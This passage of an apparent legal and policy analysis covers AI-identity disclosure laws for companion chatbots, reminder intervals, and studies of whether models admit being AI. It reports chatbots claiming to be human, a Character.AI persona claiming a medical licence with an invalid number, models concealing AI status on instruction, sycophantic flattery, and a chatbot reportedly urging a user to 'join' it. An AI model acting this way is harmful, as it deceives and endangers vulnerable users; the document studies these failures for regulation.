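- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which doesn't tell users whether this particular conversation is with one
- "This system uses LLMs", which means nothing to someone who doesn't know that an LLM is a large language model
- a hidden watermark, which only software can detect

The guidelines warn of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear too often, and recommend fitting the notice to the context. The legal standard doesn't depend on whether people behave differently after reading the notice.

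### Four cases

The next table applies the triggers to four situations. Like the earlier table of products, it interprets the wording.

| Law | App named "AI Girlfriend" | Phone agent with a natural voice | AI agent emailing a stranger | Human sending AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | No notice: the name removes the deception | Probably none: the law concerns online accounts | Only if the sender means to deceive for a sale or a vote | Probably none: a person sends the messages |
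| California, SB 243 | Probably none for adults | None if it only does customer service | None: not a companion | None |
| Maine | Probably none | Notice if a business is dealing with a consumer | Notice if a business writes to a consumer and the email could pass for a person's | Probably none |
| Utah | If the user asks | If the person asks; at the start for high-risk regulated services | If a supplier sends it in a consumer transaction and the recipient asks | Probably none if the review is real |
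| New York and Washington companion laws | Notice | None unless it is also a companion | None | None |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Notice, on the Commission's reading | Notice | Notice, including whom the agent acts for | None if the human properly reviews the drafts |

SB 243 probably doesn't require an app called "AI Girlfriend" to tell adults that it is an AI, because a reasonable person who installs it and chooses the character's hair colour wouldn't believe that the character was human. The user may still fall in love with the character, but those feelings don't affect the test. The reasonable-person test can therefore exempt some of the products that people become most attached to, provided that the operator is open about what it is selling.

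The app's name doesn't always make it clear that a user is talking to an AI. If the name appears only in the app store, and the chat shows a photograph and the name Emma, a user who returns after a month has less evidence that Emma is an AI. Apps such as Linky, which mix people and AI characters, are harder to judge, because a user can know that the app contains AI and still be wrong about whether a particular stranger is human. SB 243 refers to a person "interacting with a companion chatbot", which suggests that the test applies to that conversation and not to the app in general.

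In the EU, the guidelines make it hard for the provider of an app open to the public to argue that the name makes the use of AI obvious. A better argument may be that the name, displayed prominently above the chat, is itself the notice, since Article 50(1) doesn't prescribe a technique. A sentence stating that the character isn't human would be safer. EU consumer law may also require the company to disclose that the service runs on AI before the user subscribes, even if this is obvious.

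People are more likely to mistake a phone agent for a human when its voice sounds human, but neither California's SB 1001 nor its companion chatbot law is likely to help them. A phone call is probably not an "online account" under SB 1001, and an agent that only books appointments isn't a companion. Maine's law expressly covers spoken communication. Utah requires an answer when a caller asks whether the voice is human, so a caller who doesn't ask may never be told.

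Companion laws protect a chatbot's users, but not a stranger who receives an email from an AI agent. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act protects anyone the system deals with directly. The European Commission applies this to agents that write and send messages, and suggests putting an AI label at the top of the email. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will contact people, it must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact is reasonably likely.

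The Commission also wants the agent to identify the person it is acting for. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls this a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50. Knowing who that person is helps someone who receives an offer from a machine. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI, and a provider could reasonably argue that the Commission has added a second duty.

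Most of these laws depend on whether a person is really taking part in the conversation. According to insideARM's *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*, Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that produce unscripted output with "limited or no human oversight". The EU guidelines require no notice for AI replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation, but a human merely being able to step in does not remove the requirement.

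Neither source specifies how much review is enough. An employee who reads each draft and changes some of them is clearly the one talking to the customer, but one who approves drafts in thirty chats at once, spending a few seconds on each, probably isn't, even though they press "send" every time. A company that relies on human review should therefore record how long its staff spend on drafts and how often they change them.

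## Claims to be human or to be a licensed professional

A chatbot can claim to be human even when the operator displays a notice saying it is an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Character.AI chat screen from January 2026 with the words "This is A.I." in small type. That line is part of the interface, but the language model writes the character's replies. If the persona is a 24-year-old barista called Mia, the model could plausibly answer yes to "Are you real?" A law that requires only a notice doesn't forbid that answer, so some states also require operators to try to keep the chatbot from claiming to be human.

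### Every user or only minors

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice.

The wording about conflicting output could cover a lot. A character that describes its childhood in Spokane hasn't claimed to be human, but the story is hard to reconcile with a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". Companion apps sell such stories, and Rauh and colleagues list the "background story" among the features users can customise. Read literally, the law would restrict much of the fiction that adults want from these apps. A court would more likely ask whether the output could make someone doubt the notice, and a wizard character's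 memories of learning magic at school would not do that.

An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human. No operator could have guaranteed that, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The enacted law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent such claims, so one false answer isn't automatically a violation, and a case will depend on what the operator did to prevent it.

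Washington's law doesn't define "reasonable measures". The same phrase appears in Colorado's duties towards minors, and under that state's draft rules, whether measures are reasonable depends on how effective the available safeguards are and whether the operator tested, monitored and corrected its product. Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence how courts and regulators elsewhere read similar wording.

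Several other states ban claims to be human only when the user is a minor, according to Tobey and colleagues. A 70-year-old widower there whose companion chatbot claims to be a real woman has only the disclosure notice to protect him. The same may be true of a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date, because most of the companion laws protect minors only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age.

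Washington's rule is better for an adult who sincerely asks whether a companion is human, since that person gains nothing from a false answer. There is still a reasonable argument for exempting adults, who can choose fiction for themselves. California's SB 243 doesn't ban chatbots from claiming to be human when talking to adults, but a character that makes this claim is more likely to mislead a reasonable person and so trigger the notice requirement.

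### Posing as a therapist, doctor or lawyer

A user who knows that a chatbot is software can still believe that it is qualified to treat depression, and a notice that it isn't human doesn't correct that belief. The Next Web points out that a character can identify itself as AI and still claim to be a licensed psychiatrist.

Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots and restrict such claims. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. Several of the companion laws place a similar restriction on operators that program a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional or permit it to do so. The word "permit" matters on platforms where users write the characters, because the company can't avoid responsibility simply by blaming the user who created a psychiatrist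 character.

Colorado's companion law extends the restriction to other professions, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. Connecticut bans offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of harmful interactions. These include "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions, whether or not the chatbot claims to be a professional.

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Tennessee with Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont, but "ban" is too strong for at least Tennessee's law. A chatbot that tells a user it isn't a therapist and then talks them through a panic attack wouldn't break SB 1580, though a ban on AI therapy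 itself could forbid the conversation.

An earlier draft of Washington's law required a notice that the chatbot is not a health care professional whenever a user sought medical advice, but the enacted law doesn't mention professional status. Its general ban on claiming to be human may still apply to a chatbot that claims to have a medical licence, since only people hold such licences and the chatbot is arguably also claiming to be human.

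### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has no companion law, so it is relying on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine without a licence. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April.

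The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication would help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and seven years in practice. When asked about Pennsylvania, she said she was licensed there too and gave a licence number, which the state says is invalid.

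The state wants an injunction, and under the Act it doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. According to The Next Web, Character.AI responded that it has never claimed to provide medical advice and that its terms of service make clear that characters aren't real. The company has a point, since "You are her patient" reads like the premise of a story. But the investigator asked about his own state, and a patient might rely on a licence number outside the story. The harder question for the court may be whether a company practises medicine when its model generates such a claim. Users have created more than 18 million characters, according to the complaint, so the company could hardly check them all by hand.

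Other companion apps produce the same kind of claim. The news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter asked for these claims and, where an app had no ready-made doctor, wrote a description to create one. The test therefore shows that the apps failed to block the claim, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

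The Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) describes open-ended conversations with five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. The group also found weak guardrails, flattery and poor privacy protection.

### What models answer when someone asks

The best evidence on claims to be human comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen and colleagues wrote 20 questions asking whether the user was talking to a human or an AI, such as "Are you a human?" and "Is this conversation with an AI assistant?" They combined each question with 35 sets of instructions and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text cases per model. In the voice tests, six synthetic voices asked each question, for a total of 42,000 cases per model.

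The researchers tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek Chat V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and EVI, from the voice AI company Hume. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI in speech. The instructions were of four kinds:

| Instructions | How often the models disclosed that they were AI, in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models; EVI was well below the rest |
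| Play a person with a given name, age and sex | Under 50% for most models |
| Play that person and never leave the role | Lower still |
| Play that person and conceal being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row is the most worrying for companion apps. Giving the models only a name and an age, with no instruction to hide anything, made most of them fail more than half the time. Adding a description of personality and manner of speech, about 200 words long, generally made them fail even more often, and a companion persona is likely to be at least that detailed.

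Speech didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

The researchers then added an instruction to always disclose being an AI when asked. For GPT-4o in text, this helped only when the model was playing a plain assistant. For EVI, it helped in text but made almost no difference in speech. When another instruction also told the model to conceal that it was an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. An operator can't assume that adding a disclosure instruction to its persona is enough to solve the problem.

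Each test in this study was a single question in English, with no earlier conversation, and the researchers tested models, not finished apps. A companion app might add a filter that catches the question, in which case its users would get truthful answers more often than the researchers did.

The institute's larger follow-up, *RealityTest* (2026), covers 17 text models and six speech models in five languages. It uses questions from real people and gives each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, but no instruction about disclosure. When users asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in 92% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31% and Mistral Large in 8%. Speech models ranged from 10% to 57%.

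The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. A regulator that tests an app with one standard question could therefore get a misleading result.

Models disclosed that they were AI in 61% of companion scenarios, a comparatively high rate. The rate was lowest, at 17%, in text conversations on dating sites, one of the settings where people are least likely to know that they are talking to an AI. Instructions to conceal were again effective. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in almost 90% of cases when it had no role, but in fewer than 5% after a one-sentence instruction not to. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had found a disclosure rate of zero for three commercial models instructed to keep up a human persona.

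Both of the institute's studies count evasive answers as failures, although a chatbot that changes the subject hasn't claimed to be human. Across the main *RealityTest* evaluation, 45% of answers disclosed that the chatbot wasn't human, 35% claimed to be human and 20% were evasive. Claims to be human, which Washington's law expressly names, therefore made up nearly two-thirds of the failures.

### Identity and role

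Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should always answer truthfully when someone asks directly whether it is an AI. They want developers to build this behaviour into the model, through training or a closely attached filter, so that a company using the model can't remove it as easily as an on-screen label. Scammers can leave out such labels, and phone calls can't display them.

The proposal separates questions about identity from questions about role. "Are you a human?" is about identity, and a chatbot can't truthfully say yes because a system can't be both an AI and a human. The proposal treats "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a woman?" as questions about a role, which an AI can play, so the chatbot may say yes. A character could also answer "What was your childhood like?" without disclosing that it is an AI, because the user hasn't asked what it is.

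That last exception is the weakest part of the proposal. *RealityTest* asked 784 people what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", and 11% were requests for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. These people may ask about childhood to test whether they are talking to a human, and the proposal would let a chatbot pass with an invented answer. The low share of direct questions also weakens Utah's rule, which mostly depends on the user asking clearly.

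### A user who wants the fiction never to break

Suppose an adult starts a romantic role-play with a chatbot and tells it never to break character. A month later the user writes, "Wait, you're still an AI, right?" Gausen and colleagues classify this as a reality test, which overrides any role-play. The model should step out of the role, confirm that it is an AI and offer to continue. The earlier request doesn't change this, because the same user may want immersion at some times and clarity at others.

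Breaking character for one sentence to answer truthfully seems justified, even though the user is an adult who asked for exactly this experience and may regard the interruption as a fault. If the question was part of the game, a truthful answer spoils a moment. That is much less serious than giving a false answer to a user who has begun to wonder whether the character is a person, which could confirm the mistake.

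The proposal works less well when the question clearly belongs to the plot. When a vampire hunter asks a stranger at the inn "Are you human?", he wants to know whether the stranger is a vampire. Gausen and colleagues would still treat this as an identity question, and a model that followed the rule strictly would interrupt the scene for no benefit. Washington's law has no exception for users who consent, but a court could decide that a character's line in an obvious story isn't a "claim". A cautious operator could have the model briefly say that it is an AI and then continue the scene.

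The researchers also considered a fixed safe phrase that would always make a model disclose that it is not human. They rejected it because users would have to know the phrase, developers in different countries might not agree on one, and anyone trying to disable the safeguard would know what to target.

### Which rules this behaviour would break

The table below shows how the laws, including those that take effect in 2027, would apply to the behaviour in these tests if a companion app gave its users the same answers. The EU entries follow the Commission's guidelines on users who ask what a system is.

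| Behaviour | Rules it would probably break |
|---|---|
| Claims to be human when an adult asks | Washington, unless the operator took reasonable measures; Utah, in a consumer transaction; EU |
| Makes the same claim to a known minor | The same rules, and those of the states that protect only minors |
| Evades the question | Utah, in a consumer transaction; EU; Washington is doubtful |
| Claims to be a licensed psychiatrist | Tennessee; Colorado; Pennsylvania, if the court accepts the state's argument |
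| Invents a human childhood | Possibly Washington, if the story could make the user doubt the notice |

In Washington, the operator's own instructions may decide the case. An operator that tells its model to conceal that it is an AI can't plausibly argue that it took reasonable measures. That argument is also weak for an operator that only wrote a persona and never checked how the character answers when asked whether it is an AI, because published tests show that a persona alone often leads to a false answer.

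A small company that licenses its model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a filter that detects questions about identity and supplies a truthful reply. Gausen and colleagues warn that people can trick such filters. But a filter tested on many wordings, in long role-plays as well as new chats, would still be much better evidence that the company took reasonable measures than a line in the persona prompt.

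## Repeated reminders during use

A reminder is an identity notice that the operator repeats at set intervals while someone is chatting, sometimes with advice to take a break. All twelve states with companion laws require reminders for at least some users. The usual interval is three hours of continuing conversation, so people who chat in short bursts may never see one.

### The intervals

New York, Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder at least every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon use the same interval but, according to MultiState, only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists the same rule for Georgia, but MultiState lists only a reminder every three hours for all users. Hawaii requires hourly reminders for minors. As of December 2026, only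 the requirements in New York, California and Hawaii are in force.

The New York, California and Washington laws give no reason for the three-hour interval. New York adopted it first, and the other states seem to have copied it.

Some proposals have called for reminders more than once an hour. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). An earlier version required a reminder every 30 minutes. Senators removed that provision before the vote but kept a notice at the start of each conversation, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model.

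Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported in July that China's rules require a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when the system detects signs of dependency. American reminders depend only on time, so someone who is becoming dependent sees the same reminders as someone playing a word game.

### How California dropped its reminders for adults

SB 243 originally required reminders every three hours for all users, like New York's law. Amendments of 4 September 2025 kept them only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. According to Bennett's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for the legislature, the same round of amendments limited the opening notice to cases where the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, and exempted smart speakers and video games. The analysis notes that the bill lost some support because of the changes, but does not explain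 why legislators made them.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and complained that the amendments "sharply dial back notifications for users". TechNet, a technology industry association, continued to oppose the bill. It argued that because users could sue, an operator might be liable for a glitch as trivial as one missed three-hourly notice.

After the amendments, SB 243 probably doesn't require an openly artificial romantic companion to give adults an opening notice or any reminders, even if they chat with it all night.

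LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the enacted text, keeps the reminders for users known to be minors. It requires a notice at least every three hours "for continuing companion chatbot interactions" that reminds the minor to take a break and states that the chatbot is not human. The operator must provide the notice "by default", which suggests that someone can turn it off, but the law doesn't specify whether that is the parent or the child.

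This reminder probably applies only until 31 December 2026, because SB 1119 seems to delete it as of the next day. Another bill would have kept the three-hourly reminder in the same section of the code, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), but the Assembly moved that bill to its inactive file on 30 August. Operators would be wise to keep the old reminders running until SB 1119's duties start on 1 July 2027. Doing so costs almost nothing and avoids an argument about whether the legislature meant to leave a gap.

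From July, the text on GovBuddy requires "usage reminders" for children and a notice that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". It sets no interval for either. This matters less because the default settings end a child's session after one hour, so a reminder every three hours would appear only if a parent had raised the limit. Adults will also get reminders on apps whose operators don't determine users' ages.

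### Six half-hour sessions

Suppose someone chats for three hours a day in six half-hour sessions. If the reminder timer restarts with each session, they will never see an hourly or three-hourly reminder. If the timer counts total time for the day, they will see an hourly reminder three times, or a three-hourly reminder once, as the last session ends. A law that required a notice at the start of every session would give them six notices a day.

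The result therefore depends on what counts as one interaction, but none of these statutes defines "interaction" or states how long a pause must last before a new one begins. The last column of the table gives the most likely reading of each statute.

| Law and user | Notice at the start | Repeated notice | Six half-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all users | At the beginning of any interaction, but no more than once a day | Every three hours for "continuing" interactions | One notice |
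| Washington, adults | At the beginning of the interaction | Every three hours during "continued" interaction | Probably six notices |
| Washington, known minors | At the beginning of the interaction | Every hour during "continuous" interaction | Probably six notices |
| SB 243, adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled; no time given | None | Often no notice |
| SB 243, known minors | A disclosure, with no time given | Every three hours for "continuing" interactions | Perhaps one disclosure, no reminders |
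| SB 1119, children, from July 2027 | Notice required, with no time given | "Periodically" during "extended" interactions | Unclear, but by default the child can't start a fifth session |

New York's text is the clearest. The section published by the New York State Senate says the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", so if a user starts six sessions in a day, the other five can begin without one. Mitrani also reads the law as requiring a notice every day, or every three hours while an interaction continues. An earlier bill, also published by the Senate, had no daily cap and would probably have led to six notices.

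Washington's wording is harder to interpret. The state legislature defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". This suggests that an interaction is a single sitting, and that each sitting needs its own notice.

An operator could argue the opposite from the bill's history. The original version, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, required a notice at the beginning of the interaction and, separately, at the beginning of each new session. Legislators later dropped the clause about sessions, perhaps because they didn't want a notice every session. But they may instead have dropped it because it repeated the clause about interactions, and this explanation fits the definition better. To be safe, an operator in Washington should show the notice whenever a user returns after a real break.

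If a court gave the words "continued" and "continuous" different meanings, a short pause could restart the hourly clock for a child but not the three-hourly clock for an adult. Legislators are unlikely to have intended to make the child's reminder easier to avoid.

China's draft rules of December 2025 instead include a reminder at first use and at each new login, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards and regulation in China. A user could therefore get six reminders in a day by logging in six times, or none by staying logged in all day.

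Only SB 1119 clearly adds up time across sessions. Its two-hour daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, so a child can't avoid it by closing the app or switching characters. The child can still go to another company's app, where the count starts from zero.

There don't appear to be any published measurements of how long companion chat sessions last. Bennett reports that the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day chatting, but this comes from a statistics website and is a daily total. If that figure is right, an average user who did all of that chatting in one sitting would stop about an hour before the first reminder, which New York and Washington require every three hours.

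A reminder every three hours may still reach the heaviest users, whom averages hide. Someone who chats for five hours without stopping will see one. The interval makes sense for breaking up very long sessions, but it is a much weaker way to limit attachment, because someone who opens the app for a few minutes twenty times a day may be just as attached.

### The argument that reminders can do harm

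The main academic criticism comes from an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. They argue that mandatory reminders may not reduce dependence and could make some vulnerable people feel worse, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

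Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that a chatbot should never lie to a user about its status and that its marketing shouldn't be ambiguous either. The criticism of repeated reminders concerns their use with people who have knowingly chosen to talk to a machine.

The two researchers start from the premise that people with strong attachments to chatbots usually know they are talking to software. Several studies have found this, including their own study of Replika users, who described long friendships and romances with a product they knew was an AI. That study relied on users' own accounts, and Replika's maker openly advertises it as an AI, so the finding may not hold for apps that are less open about it.

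If these users already know the chatbot isn't human, ignorance can't be the cause of their attachment, but a reminder might still weaken it. A person can know something and still not have it in mind during an intense conversation. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accepted that users know and defended the reminder as an interruption. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that no evidence shows the interruption works, but the studies of what users know don't show that it fails.

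Their next premise is that some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it is a machine. They expect it not to judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that decades of research link sharing intimate details to stronger emotional attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage users to confide more, which could deepen their attachment and reveal more about them to a company that doesn't owe them a therapist's confidentiality. There is evidence for the separate steps, but the claim that a reminder triggers them is an inference.

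The premise about distress also has mixed support. Research has described a "bittersweet paradox" in which users draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer that a reminder could deepen that sadness in someone who has nobody else. Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved in ways far outside what they expected. But those users were upset because their companion seemed to have changed, and a line of text in the interface doesn't change the character. A reminder spoken by the character would be closer to what upset them, so operators should probably keep reminders in the interface.

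Most alarmingly, telling someone that a companion can't be reached in this reality might strengthen a wish to leave this reality and join it. The evidence comes from individual cases. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo also told Higley about two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community devoted to moving into alternate realities. Both had regularly talked to chatbots before they died. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it isn't clear whether the interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both. These cases don't show that a reminder prompted anyone's death, but they are a good reason to test the wording carefully before showing it to millions of people.

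The wording of the reminder may matter a great deal. Higley's article attributes the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" to New York's law, but that phrase comes from the earlier bill and isn't in the enacted section. The law requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, so operators can leave out the statement about emotion, which is the part most likely to hurt users.

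Leaving out the harsher sentence about emotion also has a drawback. Laestadius points out that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Telling them it is "not a human" doesn't correct that belief, while the sentence about emotion at least addresses it.

### The case for reminders

Some users mistake a chatbot for a person. Bennett recounts press reports about a Belgian father of two who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He eventually came to believe that Eliza was a real person, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged him to "join" her. His wish to join her grew alongside this false belief, which a reminder might have challenged. One case can't show that a reminder would have worked, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument about users who already know they are talking to a chatbot doesn't apply to him.

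Kokal notes that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such notifications. Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that systems should remind users when they begin to confuse virtual emotional connections with real relationships, and encourage them to spend more time with friends and family.

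This is a better trigger than a fixed time interval if the system can tell confused users from lonely ones. Confused users can learn from a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, but the reminder may only hurt lonely users who already know that. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest in emotionally intense conversations. Signs of dependency could trigger China's pop-ups for both kinds of user.

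Reminders to take a break avoid much of this difficulty, because a message such as "You've been chatting for an hour" doesn't tell users that their companion isn't real. Criticisms of reminders mostly concern the statement that the chatbot isn't human, so they are a weak argument against break reminders. SB 243 puts both messages in one notice, whereas SB 1119 lists usage reminders and the AI notice separately, which would let operators show them at different times.

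### No field trials

No one appears to have published a field trial of periodic reminders or break prompts in a companion app. Researchers have tested single notices and constant labels, but those experiments can't show what happens when a message interrupts a long conversation with a familiar character. Laestadius told Kokal that the people of most interest are in emotional crisis, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory or get ethical approval to study. The big chatbot companies hold the relevant data, and Laestadius wants them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

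No published study appears to have measured how soon companion users stop noticing a repeated reminder. A notice at the start of every session would close the gap in the six-session example, but that user would then see about 180 notices in a 30-day month, compared with 30 under New York's daily rule. Repetition like this is how people develop the "banner blindness" that the European Commission warns about. Users should take longer to start ignoring a three-hourly reminder, though mainly because most of them would rarely see it.

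Operators can reduce some of the risk while they wait for evidence. New York and Washington require a reminder "at least" every three hours, which allows earlier reminders. Neither law has an exception for a user in distress, so an operator can't postpone a required reminder because the conversation has turned to suicide. But it can show the reminder early, for example after two hours, when the user is talking about a film, and restart the three-hour clock then.

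## What identity notices do to trust, reliance and persuasion

Researchers have run several large experiments on single notices and labels that stay on the screen, but not on repeated reminders. When people already know that they are talking to an AI, adding a label has made no measurable difference to how much it persuades them. A label can matter when they would otherwise believe that they are talking to a human. Telling people what the chatbot is meant to achieve has reduced its influence even when they already knew it was an AI.

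### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An identity notice could affect trust, reliance, persuasion or attachment, and a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others.

| Outcome | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the belief that the chatbot will help | Ratings of how honest, reliable, capable or well-intentioned it seems |
| Reliance | A behaviour: acting on what the chatbot says | Whether people follow a recommendation, or how far they move their own estimate towards its advice |
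| Persuasion | A change of opinion | The same question before and after the conversation, often on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Attachment | An emotional bond | Ratings of closeness, interviews and chat logs, ideally over weeks or months |

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) separates trust and reliance from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system itself. A notice can bring users' trust closer to what the chatbot deserves or move it further away, but it can't make the chatbot more trustworthy.

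Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring reliance. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describes experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than humans. In other experiments, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. Many studies of notices only ask people whether they intend to follow the advice or use the chatbot again, and don't observe whether they do.

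Attachment is the hardest of the four to study in a short experiment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies attachment theory to chatbots. According to that theory, people become attached to partners who seem safe and reliable, and that impression takes time to form. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for attachment in companion users' chats. Its examples include people who turn to a companion more and more for reassurance, and a user who is "completely heartbroken" because the chatbot no longer seems to listen. A ten-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is unlikely to produce this kind of attachment.

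### A label on a persuasive chatbot

The most direct test of an identity notice took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's notice duty began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants rated the policy before and after the chat. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to use facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

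The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups, which all used the same chatbot:

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No notice | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | A card stating that the partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent | The same card with the chatbot's goal and instructions added, and a banner about its goal | 6.3 points |

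The label was hard to miss but made no measurable difference to participants' opinions, to how warmly they felt about the chatbot or to whether they thought it had tried to manipulate them. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, the banner appeared above and below the messages, and 97.8% of the label group later remembered the label.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that a label is ineffective, because a study may find no effect simply because it is too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting the data, they chose a margin of 3.7 points in either direction. Separate tests then ruled out both a reduction and an increase in persuasion of at least that size.

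The choice of margin is a matter of judgment, and this one is fairly generous. A reduction of 3.7 points would be almost 30% of the control group's shift, and many regulators would be pleased to achieve that. The estimated difference between the first two groups is more informative. It was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to 2 points. The label may therefore have reduced persuasion by up to about a sixth, but probably not by more.

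Participants probably didn't need the label, which would explain the result. In every group, including the control group, which saw no label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group mistakenly remembered seeing an AI label.

This makes the experiment a good guide to apps whose users know they are using a chatbot, but a poor one to phone agents or strangers on a dating site. It also can't show how a notice affects the few people who don't know, because there were only five to ten of them in the control group of 509, too few to affect the average. On a service with ten million users, the same share would be at least 100,000 people.

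### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Companion users want to talk about other people more often than about policy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested notices in that kind of conversation. The final sample was 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone, for example over excluding a friend. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy".

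One group saw no banner. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is close to the notice that New York's companion law requires. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

Compared with no banner, the plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including how much participants trusted the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, how willing they were to use it again and how convinced they were that they had been in the right.

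The two stronger warnings slightly reduced trust. Moral trust, meaning trust in the chatbot's honesty and good intentions, changed most. It fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the warning that mentioned only the chatbot's tendency to agree. A typical person who saw that warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group without one. Willingness to return also fell slightly. Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt, which is probably the closest of these measures to attachment.

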